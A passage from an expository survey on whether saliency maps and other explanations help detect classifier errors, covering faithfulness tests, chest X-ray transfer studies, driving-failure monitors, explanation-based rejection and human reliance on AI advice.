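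## Does a plausible explanation show that a prediction is correct?

Software that reads medical images often shows a heatmap next to each prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the assumption behind this practice: if the model relied on the wrong part of the image, a reader will notice. A reject option could apply the same reasoning automatically and accept a prediction only if its map lies where the evidence should be. The reasoning has four premises:

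1. The map is faithful, so it shows which parts of the image the prediction depended on.
2. Correct predictions depend on the right region, and wrong predictions do not.
3. The map contains information about errors that the model's confidence does not.
4. These relations still hold in the place where people use the model.

An explanation can help detect errors even if it is unfaithful. In the system that Jacovi and Goldberg invented, unfaithful heatmaps separated right from wrong predictions perfectly. But when heatmaps are unfaithful, there is no reason to expect the sensible-looking ones to accompany correct predictions, and only an experiment could show that they do.

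### Is the map faithful?

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared the maps of two networks that always give the same predictions. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If we add a constant $m$ to every input and replace $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$, the value of the neuron stays the same:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

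The rest of the network is unaffected, so a faithful method should produce the same map for both versions. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which are white on black. One network received black as 0 and white as 1, and the other black as −1 and white as 0. A common method multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient at that pixel. If the gradient is 3 everywhere, a white pixel on the digit has an attribution of 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, while a black background pixel goes from 0 to −3. The attribution moves from the digit to the background, although both networks compute the same thing.

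The plain gradient passed this test. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, but failed with a baseline of all zeros, which is black in one network's input encoding and white in the other's. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to the inputs instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients map even with the black baseline.

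A method can also fail in the opposite way, by producing the same map for very different models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of an ImageNet classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were.

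The integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, even though the signed attributions no longer correlated with the original ones. They also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures much like some of these maps. A person therefore can't tell from a crisp outline of a bird whether it has anything to do with the prediction.

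These tests are less conclusive than they first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

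Another problem, which matters more for detecting errors, is that an explanation map can highlight many of the same pixels for the predicted class and the runner-up. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed a map for each of these two classes on every image and measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the maps shared. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, it passed with the last convolutional layer but failed with the normalisation layer after it.

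Maps can overlap heavily and still be faithful. If a network gives similar scores to "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80", both scores depend on the digits, so both maps should highlight them. But a highlighted digit then doesn't help a reader tell which of the two labels is right. Williamson and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that the predicted class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses it with. Their method passed on all four networks, although on VGG-19, masking the pixels it highlighted lowered the confidence less than masking the pixels highlighted by three older methods.

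Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, most of them vision transformers, and found that the best methods for convolutional networks are often not the best for transformers. Grad-CAM-type methods usually scored highest at highlighting a point inside a box drawn around the object. But a comparison with exact outlines showed that these scores were high mostly because the test was easy, not because the maps were accurate. A common measure of faithfulness hardly distinguished between the methods.

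### Do wrong predictions depend on the wrong region?

Even a perfectly faithful map can look right when the prediction is wrong. For example, a network that misreads an 80 as a 30 has probably used the digits, as it should. The opposite happened with the wolf classifier from the first section, where most of the predictions shown to participants were right but all depended on the background. The study by Chapagai and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of how common such cases are.

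They trained two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on X-rays of other patients from that hospital and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision is a yes or no on whether one X-ray shows one finding, such as an enlarged heart. Each network made 303,768 decisions across 12 findings, eight of which had labels at Stanford. A "flag" is a decision that the finding is present.

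| Site | X-rays | Decisions per network | Source of the labels | Wrong flags (DenseNet / ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 262,008 | text of the radiology reports | 64% / 66% |
| Stanford | 720 | 5,760 | agreement of 3 or 5 radiologists | 47% / 49% |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | 36,000 | agreement of 5 radiologists | 57% / 63% |

About half or more of the flags were wrong, so a check that worked would have had plenty of errors to catch. Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before the analysis:

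- At a new hospital, maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
- Adding the concentration to the network's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

They measured concentration by anatomical enrichment. Let $R$ be the chest region, which software outlines from the lungs and the heart, and let $L(u) \ge 0$ be the attribution of pixel $u$ in the whole image $\Omega$. Then

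$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}.$$

If 80% of the attribution lies in a chest region that covers 50% of the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the area accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps looked plausible by this measure for both correct and wrong flags, with median enrichments between 1.55 and 1.67. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, so rejecting those flags could make little difference. At NIH, even if all the rejected flags were wrong, the share of wrong flags would fall only from 64% to 63%.

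A stricter enrichment threshold would not have helped either, because enrichment barely separated correct flags from wrong ones. At NIH, its error AUROC was 0.484 for the DenseNet and 0.524 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The margin, which is the distance between the network's logit and the threshold for a flag, did much better at 0.646 and 0.660, though these values are modest for a confidence score.

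A stricter check could require the map to peak on the finding itself, rather than anywhere in the chest. Stanford's data include radiologists' outlines of the findings. Among outlined findings that the DenseNet correctly flagged, the map peaked inside the outline 69% of the time. For the transformer, the figure was 15%. The stricter check would therefore reject nearly a third of these correct flags from the DenseNet and most of those from the transformer. It would also require the finding's location, which doesn't exist when a network flags a finding that isn't there.

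The maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings that other radiologists had also located, the DenseNet's peak fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the point the radiologists chose. The result also depended heavily on the finding. The peak fell inside the box for 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi.

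### Can the map add anything to the confidence?

A map is computed entirely from the image and the model. Once we know both, the map tells us nothing new:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{image, map}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{image})$$

Maps can still help, because a reject option usually works with a single confidence value, which leaves out most of what is in the image. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its predictions for 100 signs and is right about 90 of them. For 80 signs the map highlights the sign, and 76 of those predictions (95%) are right. For the other 20 it highlights the background, and 14 (70%) are right. The map therefore separates more accurate predictions from less accurate ones with the same confidence.

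A saliency map can also make information easier to learn from limited data. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the errors of a network that steers a car. They trained one version on saliency maps and another on the camera images. At steering angles up to 30 degrees, the version trained on maps detected 42% of the errors larger than five degrees, and the version trained on images detected 18%. In the sharpest turns, both detected 68%. These preliminary results include no count of false alarms and no comparison with an uncertainty estimate.

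For many convolutional networks, part of the map is simply the confidence in another form. DenseNet-121 averages each of its final feature maps over all positions, then computes a class's logit as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant, the bias. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, $w_{kc}$ its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias:

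$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc} \cdot \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

The class activation map applies the same weights at each position separately, without averaging first: $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc} A_k(u,v)$. If we add it up over all positions, we can swap the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc} \sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

So subtracting the bias from the class's logit and multiplying the result by the number of cells gives the map's total. For example, a two-by-two map with the values 6, 2, 0 and −4 has a total of 4 and an average of 1, so with a bias of −0.5 the logit is 0.5. A map with a value of 1 in every cell gives the same logit.

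In such a network, the gradient of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ is $w_{kc}/(HW)$ at every position. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. A strongly highlighted region largely reflects a high score, so a reader who becomes more confident because of it may be counting the same evidence twice.

The identity fixes the total, but not where in the image the evidence lies. Enrichment depends only on that location, and among flagged findings it was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so it could have added information. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by fitting two versions of a logistic regression on half of the NIH test patients. The basic version used the margin and the agreement between the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image, and the extended version added enrichment. The table shows the error AUROC for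 flags, with the NIH figures from the other half of the patients.

| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Basic version | With enrichment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
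| ViT, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

The 95% intervals for these changes exclude a gain above 0.011 for both networks at every site. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an improvement, because it limits how large a missed improvement could be. The transformer doesn't average its feature maps in this way, so the identity can't explain its result.

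Chapagai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and that evidence is in the chest, as it is for a correct flag.

### The relation reversed at another hospital

The DenseNet's enrichment was informative in Hanoi, with an error AUROC of 0.618, but adding it to the confidence did the most harm there. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than others with the same margin and mirror agreement, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were right more often, so the weight had the wrong sign.

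The error AUROC of enrichment was also higher on Hanoi than on NIH when Chapagai and colleagues used smaller samples and computed the maps with LIME (0.60 vs. 0.50) or SHAP (0.56 vs. 0.45) instead of Grad-CAM.

They suspect that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9, and every map for an infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, has an enrichment of 1.4. These values are close to the DenseNet's medians at NIH. Two hospitals each have 100 flags of either kind:

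| | Heart flags: right / wrong | Infiltration flags: right / wrong | Error AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 / 70 | 40 / 60 | 0.45 |
| Hospital B | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 0.70 |

All maps for the same finding are equally concentrated here, so they can't be used to tell which flags for that finding are wrong. Enrichment only shows which finding the network flagged. A check fitted at hospital A would slightly favour infiltration flags, most of which are wrong at hospital B.

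The real data fit this account fairly well. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the DenseNet's enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, and the transformer's in none of 23. The margin beat chance in 14 of the DenseNet's combinations and 18 of the transformer's. For the DenseNet, enrichment's median error AUROC within a finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Differences in label quality may also have contributed. The NIH labels come from report text and contain mistakes, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right.

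A hospital could refit the check on its own labelled cases, but in Hanoi this raised the error AUROC for flags by only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024), even though it gave enrichment a clearly positive weight (+0.348). Ranking flags by margin was more useful than ranking them by enrichment. Of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi, 57% were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

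The maps also changed between hospitals. The DenseNet's maps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare, which supports the first hypothesis for that model. The transformer's maps were less concentrated there for some findings and more concentrated for others. Like the explanation shift that Mougan and colleagues measure, a change in the maps does not show whether the predictions have become worse.

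Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to set thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well for this finding.

### Missed findings and other uses of the map

Maps were more useful for detecting errors when the network had not flagged anything. Errors in these cases are missed findings, which tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives. This makes sense if the network detected real evidence that was too weak to reach the threshold. At Stanford, preferring unflagged decisions with low enrichment would have given the DenseNet an error AUROC of 0.70, the same as the margin.

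A check fitted at NIH gave enrichment a weight close to zero, so it made almost no use of this. After refitting at Stanford, adding enrichment raised the error AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, the increase for the DenseNet was 0.024. Chapagai and colleagues added these exploratory analyses after the planned ones, but the intervals exclude zero. A hospital more concerned about missed disease than false alarms could reasonably test the idea on its own patients.

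The study also tested only one summary of the map, enrichment, which doesn't measure whether the attribution forms one spot or many, or whether it lies in the correct lung. Enrichment also doesn't account for disagreement between explanation methods, which was large. For the transformer, enrichment from Grad-CAM had a correlation of at most 0.22 with enrichment from LIME or SHAP, even though the Grad-CAM maps passed the test with random weights. Chapagai and colleagues did not try attribution methods designed for transformers or test whether radiologists would extract more information from the heatmaps than a formula does.

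An explanation can also be summarized by its size. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes VeriX+, which looks for a small set of pixels such that, if they stay fixed, changing all the others by up to a set amount is guaranteed not to change the predicted class. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the set averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. On digits and on German traffic signs, size detected errors about as well as the largest softmax value did. A classifier that used both signals correctly labeled 82% of predictions as right or wrong for the digits and 73% for the signs, in samples where half of the predictions were wrong.

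An explanation's size has little to do with whether it looks right, since a person could find 399 well-placed pixels convincing. Size measures stability, like several of the scores in the previous section, because a prediction that small changes easily overturn needs more pixels held fixed. The combined results don't show how much size adds to confidence alone. The guarantee is also slow to compute, taking about half a minute per digit and at least four minutes per sign for a small convolutional network.

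### Predicting failures of driving networks

The strongest positive results for maps come from simulated driving. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, monitored a network that steers a car from camera images. Their tool computes an attribution map for every frame and turns it into a number in one of three ways:

- the average intensity of the map;
- the change in average intensity since the previous frame;
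- the error that a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the map, having learned to do this on maps from normal driving.

ThirdEye raises an alarm when the number it computes from a map exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of normal driving in sunny weather would trigger an alarm. Nobody has to define a good map. ThirdEye looks for unusual maps, so its success would not show that plausible maps accompany correct predictions.

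Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 occasions when the simulated car left the road. About a third of these happened in bad weather or darkness, and the rest because the researchers had deliberately trained the steering network badly. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures up to three seconds in advance. Its best versions had an F₃ score of 85, compared with 57 for SelfOracle, a monitor that checks whether the camera images look unusual. The F₃ score combines the share of failures predicted with the share of alarms that were correct, and gives the first much more weight. More than half of ThirdEye's alarms were false, and the study did not compare it with any measure of the steering network's uncertainty.

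Two members of the same team later made that comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The study used the same simulations and measured uncertainty by how much the predicted steering angle varied across repeated runs with dropout or across the networks in an ensemble.

| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right | F₃ |
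|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 |

The ensemble of five predicted more failures than ThirdEye with far fewer false alarms. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles, because it has to compute a map for each frame.

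ThirdEye's score fell from 85 to 66 between the two studies, while SelfOracle's rose from 57 to 75. Grewal and colleagues changed how they divided the recordings into time windows and which thresholds they tried, so the ranking of these two monitors seems to depend on such choices. ThirdEye still scored well above SelfOracle (84 against 57) on the badly trained steering networks, where the weather was normal and the fault lay in the network. A map of the network's behaviour should help most with this kind of failure, but the ensemble of five scored higher still, at 93.

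The comparison favours the ensembles in one respect, because Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test recordings, which nobody would know in advance. However, the ensembles did well at every threshold they tried. They also didn't test the monitors in combination. Adding ThirdEye's score to an ensemble's would show whether the maps can catch any of the 6% of failures that the ensembles missed.

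## Rejecting a prediction because its explanation is poor

Some decisions need a defensible reason even when they are correct. Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant because she was born abroad, and she would have failed to repay. A reject option designed to avoid errors should accept this prediction, but one designed to avoid unjustifiable decisions should reject it. The chest X-ray results in the previous section are evidence against using explanations to find errors, but they don't establish whether a model should withhold predictions that nobody can justify.

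The two aims can lead to very different rejections. Suppose the lender's model handles 1,000 applications, and the quality of its explanations is unrelated to whether it is right:

| | Acceptable explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 720 | 180 |
| Wrong prediction | 80 | 20 |

Rejecting the 200 predictions with poor explanations removes 20 errors and 180 correct answers, so accuracy stays at 90%. The 800 remaining predictions all have acceptable explanations, but 80 are wrong. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) sorts the outputs of models that judge images into the same four groups and recommends evaluating predictions and explanations separately.

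### Should a model withhold a correct answer?

The case for withholding a prediction is strongest when the reason behind it will not hold in other settings. A chest drain can serve as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, like the chest tube in the earlier effusion example. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. A correct diagnosis that depends on the drain is of little use, because the patient is already being treated. Test accuracy may not reveal this problem, because test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

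Stradiotti and colleagues add that laws and regulations require explanations in many settings, and that a poor explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong prediction.

On the other side, the applicant or patient loses a correct answer, and whoever takes over may do worse. Chow's rule can include this trade-off if we add a cost $b$ for giving a correct answer with a poor explanation. As before, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$ and we know that its explanation is poor, rejecting is cheaper when

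$$(1-p) + p\,b > c.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, $b$ has to be above 0.11. A lender that would break the law by giving no valid reason might set $b$ close to 1 and reject. A doctor who can check the diagnosis independently might set $b$ to zero. The doctor could also use a system like the one by Lockhart and colleagues, which withholds a doubtful explanation but still gives the prediction.

Rejecting single predictions is also the wrong remedy if the model always uses a bad reason. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately discriminatory model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for Black men and success for everyone else. The model is 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass, but predicting success for everyone would be 94.8% accurate.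 All its correct predictions depend on race and gender, so a reject option that required acceptable reasons would reject them all, and it would be simpler not to use the model.

### How REX works

Stradiotti and colleagues call their method REX. It learns from labelled examples which explanations are good enough to show:

1. **Explain.** Train a classifier on one part of the data, then compute SHAP values for its predictions on another part.
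2. **Measure stability.** The software estimates SHAP values from random samples, so repeated runs give different results. Stability is the average correlation between ten explanations of the same prediction.
3. **Measure faithfulness.** Change the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant and record the average change $d_0$ in the predicted probability. Then change the relevant features and record $d_1$. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of $e^{-d_0}$ and $1 - e^{-d_1}$. If $d_0 = 0.05$ and $d_1 = 0.40$, these are 0.95 and 0.33, and faithfulness is 0.49.
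4. **Label.** Mark each explanation as high or low quality.
5. **Train the rejector.** Fit a second classifier that estimates the quality label from the SHAP values, stability and faithfulness.
6. **Set the threshold.** Choose a rejection rate that suits the people who will handle the rejected cases, or reject the same share of predictions as had low-quality explanations in the training data.

In the main experiments, an explanation counted as high quality only if it passed three tests:

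$$y = y_{\text{faithful}} \wedge y_{\text{stable}} \wedge y_{\text{plausible}}$$

The least faithful 10% of explanations and the least stable 10% failed. To assess plausibility, Stradiotti and colleagues simulated a human judge with lists of features that should or should not matter. An explanation passed if it treated more than half of the listed features correctly. In data on whether offenders commit another crime, the list contained only race and sex, which should not matter, so an explanation passed only if both had a SHAP value of zero.

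People can also flag individual features that an explanation uses wrongly. REX then makes extra training examples by adding noise to scores that should not affect the label, such as the scores nobody flagged in a low-quality explanation. This improved the results by about 2%.

### What the tests of REX measured

The AUROC in these tests measures how well a score ranks high-quality explanations above low-quality ones, not correct predictions above wrong ones. The last column gives the best result among four alternatives: prediction confidence, the novelty of the input, the novelty of the explanation, and an existing method for predicting human ratings.

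| Task | Low-quality explanations | REX | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery (synthetic patients) | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Asleep or awake | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gender of celebrities | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Income | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

REX had an advantage here because the simulated labels follow from numbers that REX also receives. In the reoffending data, for example, its inputs include the SHAP values for race and sex, and the plausibility label depends only on whether both are zero. The 0.99 therefore shows that REX can learn such a rule from about 800 labelled explanations, but not that its outputs would match a judge's assessments. When the plausibility labels came from a language model instead, REX's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87.

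Prediction confidence was a poor guide to explanation quality. On the sleep data, its AUROC was 0.24, so the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Rejecting the most confident predictions would have scored 0.76, almost as much as REX, but nobody could have known to do this without labelled explanations.

Stradiotti and colleagues also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations. Each one explained a model's estimate of the chance that a football shot would score. The model used five features, such as the distance to the goal and to the nearest defender. For each explanation, five participants who watched and played football rated how well it matched the one they would have given. Explanations with an average rating below 3 on a five-point scale counted as low quality.

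REX reached an AUROC of 0.64 on these ratings, compared with 0.46 for prediction confidence and 0.53 for the existing method for predicting human ratings. It therefore ranked more than a third of the pairs of high- and low-quality explanations in the wrong order. The dataset was also reduced to 718 explanations by excluding those on which the raters strongly disagreed, which a system in use would still have to handle.

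The experiments used linear models for the five benchmark tasks and a set of 50 small decision trees for the football task, so none of the classifiers was a deep network. The models had between 5 and 39 features, all with names that a person can judge, whereas an image has thousands of pixels. Stradiotti and colleagues state that REX does not aim to reduce wrong predictions, and suggest combining it with an ordinary reject option for that purpose.

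### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

REX's simulated judge used a list of suspicious features, which for the celebrity data contained smiling, glasses and blond hair. A harder test is whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody has listed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in the training images. In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and every training image of the youngest group had a hospital tag pasted on it. For other networks, the shortcut was stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They classed networks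 whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut models, and those below 10% as normal.

They compared attribution maps on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. On tagged X-rays, the shortcut model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm that the model relied on it. But the normal model's maps also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so the tag could look important even when the model did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

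If the engineer had only untagged images, the maps could not highlight the tag. The two models' maps still differed considerably on such images with three of the four methods, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer normally has no shortcut-free model for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not show what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

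Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For shortcut models, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, influential training examples, or scores for how much the model depends on named concepts. Explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough for them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts, only those who saw the concept scores gave a median rating of 2.

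More recent work strengthens the doubts about heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of the same photographs to tell cats from dogs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

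For all three versions and all five attribution methods, the maps gave the area containing the watermark about twice the average importance. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two versions, whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained at most 3% of the variation in this importance. The maps gave the watermark even more importance for networks that had never seen one. They seemed to highlight mostly bright, conspicuous parts of the image. Rejecting predictions whenever the map highlights a watermark would therefore reject many from networks that had not learned the shortcut.

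People cannot recognise some shortcuts even on a perfect map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Explanations that use named features can also mislead. Correll and colleagues showed 83 people the predictions of their bar exam model, some with accurate but irrelevant details such as how the candidate's grades compared with other candidates'. Nobody fully identified race and gender as the basis of the predictions. People who saw the most details were less likely to notice a problem with race or gender than those who saw the fewest.

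Looking for patterns across many explanations seems more promising. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps over many images, because a single map may not show a shortcut even if the model uses it consistently. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) does something similar for sound. Its models learned four of five planted shortcuts. The method raised no false alarms and clearly described three of the four, but it described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound.

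Someone who suspects a shortcut can test it by adding or removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) modifies chest X-rays for this purpose. Another test is to compare accuracy with and without the shortcut, but this requires reliable labels. Pedersen and colleagues found only a small gap for a more recent medical model, with an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. However, when they inspected five X-rays labelled as having no drain, they found drains in three.

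### Explaining why the system gave no answer

A person who takes over a rejected case may want to know what caused the rejection. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have led to an answer. For a loan application, the explanation might be that the system would have made a decision if the applicant had been in the current job for two years instead of two months. That decision could still be to refuse the loan, because the explanation concerns only whether the system makes a decision.

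Their original method works for classifiers that compare inputs with stored typical examples. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) extends the idea to any classifier. The extended method creates many slightly altered copies of the rejected case and records which of them the system also rejects. It then fits a small decision tree to the results and searches the tree for the smallest change that avoids rejection.

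To test this, Artelt and colleagues added noise to 30% of the features and explained the rejections that followed. The counterfactuals usually changed only about one feature and included between 4% and 50% of the noisy features, depending on the data and the classifier. A counterfactual needs only enough changes to get a prediction instead of a rejection, so it can easily leave out other causes. They did not test whether the explanations help people.

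*Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes changes to the input that would still not have led the model to answer. These can save an applicant from collecting useless documents, but can also give the false impression that nothing would help. For linear models, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) finds the smallest set of features whose values guarantee a rejection, whatever values the other features have. If that set contains only two test results, a doctor knows that correcting the other entries would not produce an answer.

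## How people use explanations and abstentions

In many workplaces, a person rather than a threshold decides whether to accept each prediction, after looking at it and perhaps at a heatmap or some similar cases. That person does the job of a reject option, so we can judge them the same way, by how well they separate right predictions from wrong ones.

### Scoring a person as a reject option

Let $A_r$ be the share of right predictions that a person accepts, and $A_w$ the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Overreliance means a high $A_w$. If we treat "accept" as a high score and "reject" as a low one, and count ties as half, the person's error AUROC is

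$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A_r - A_w).$$

Someone who accepts every prediction or decides by coin toss scores 0.5. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the score equals the share of accept-or-reject decisions the person gets right.

An explanation can make people accept more predictions without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose it raises both $A_r$ and $A_w$ by 10 percentage points, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the model is right 90% of the time, people accept nine more right predictions and one more wrong one per 100, a net gain of eight good decisions. If the model is right half of the time, they accept five more of each, so there is no net gain.

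How often people follow an AI's advice is also a poor measure of how well they decide. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 lay participants to approve or refuse 12 loans, with AI advice that was right for eight of them. Someone who followed the advice on eight loans could get anywhere from four to all 12 decisions right, while someone who followed it on 11 would get seven or nine right. In this pilot study, showing the expected profit or loss of each option made people follow the advice more often, especially when it was wrong.

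### Heatmaps and similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 lay people judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw one of these explanations:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the confidence in the label high;
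- a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, from software that knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training images of the predicted class that most resemble the new image.

The table shows the results for unaltered images, half of which the network had labelled wrongly.

| Shown besides the confidence | Everyday images: right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | AUROC | Dog breeds: right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | AUROC |
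|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 0.73 | 75.1% | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 0.74 | 77.9% | 39.5% | 0.59 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 0.73 | 79.0% | 32.5% | 0.56 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 0.72 | 71.2% | 46.2% | 0.59 |
| Similar images | 89.3% | 63.3% | 0.76 | 79.6% | 33.0% | 0.56 |

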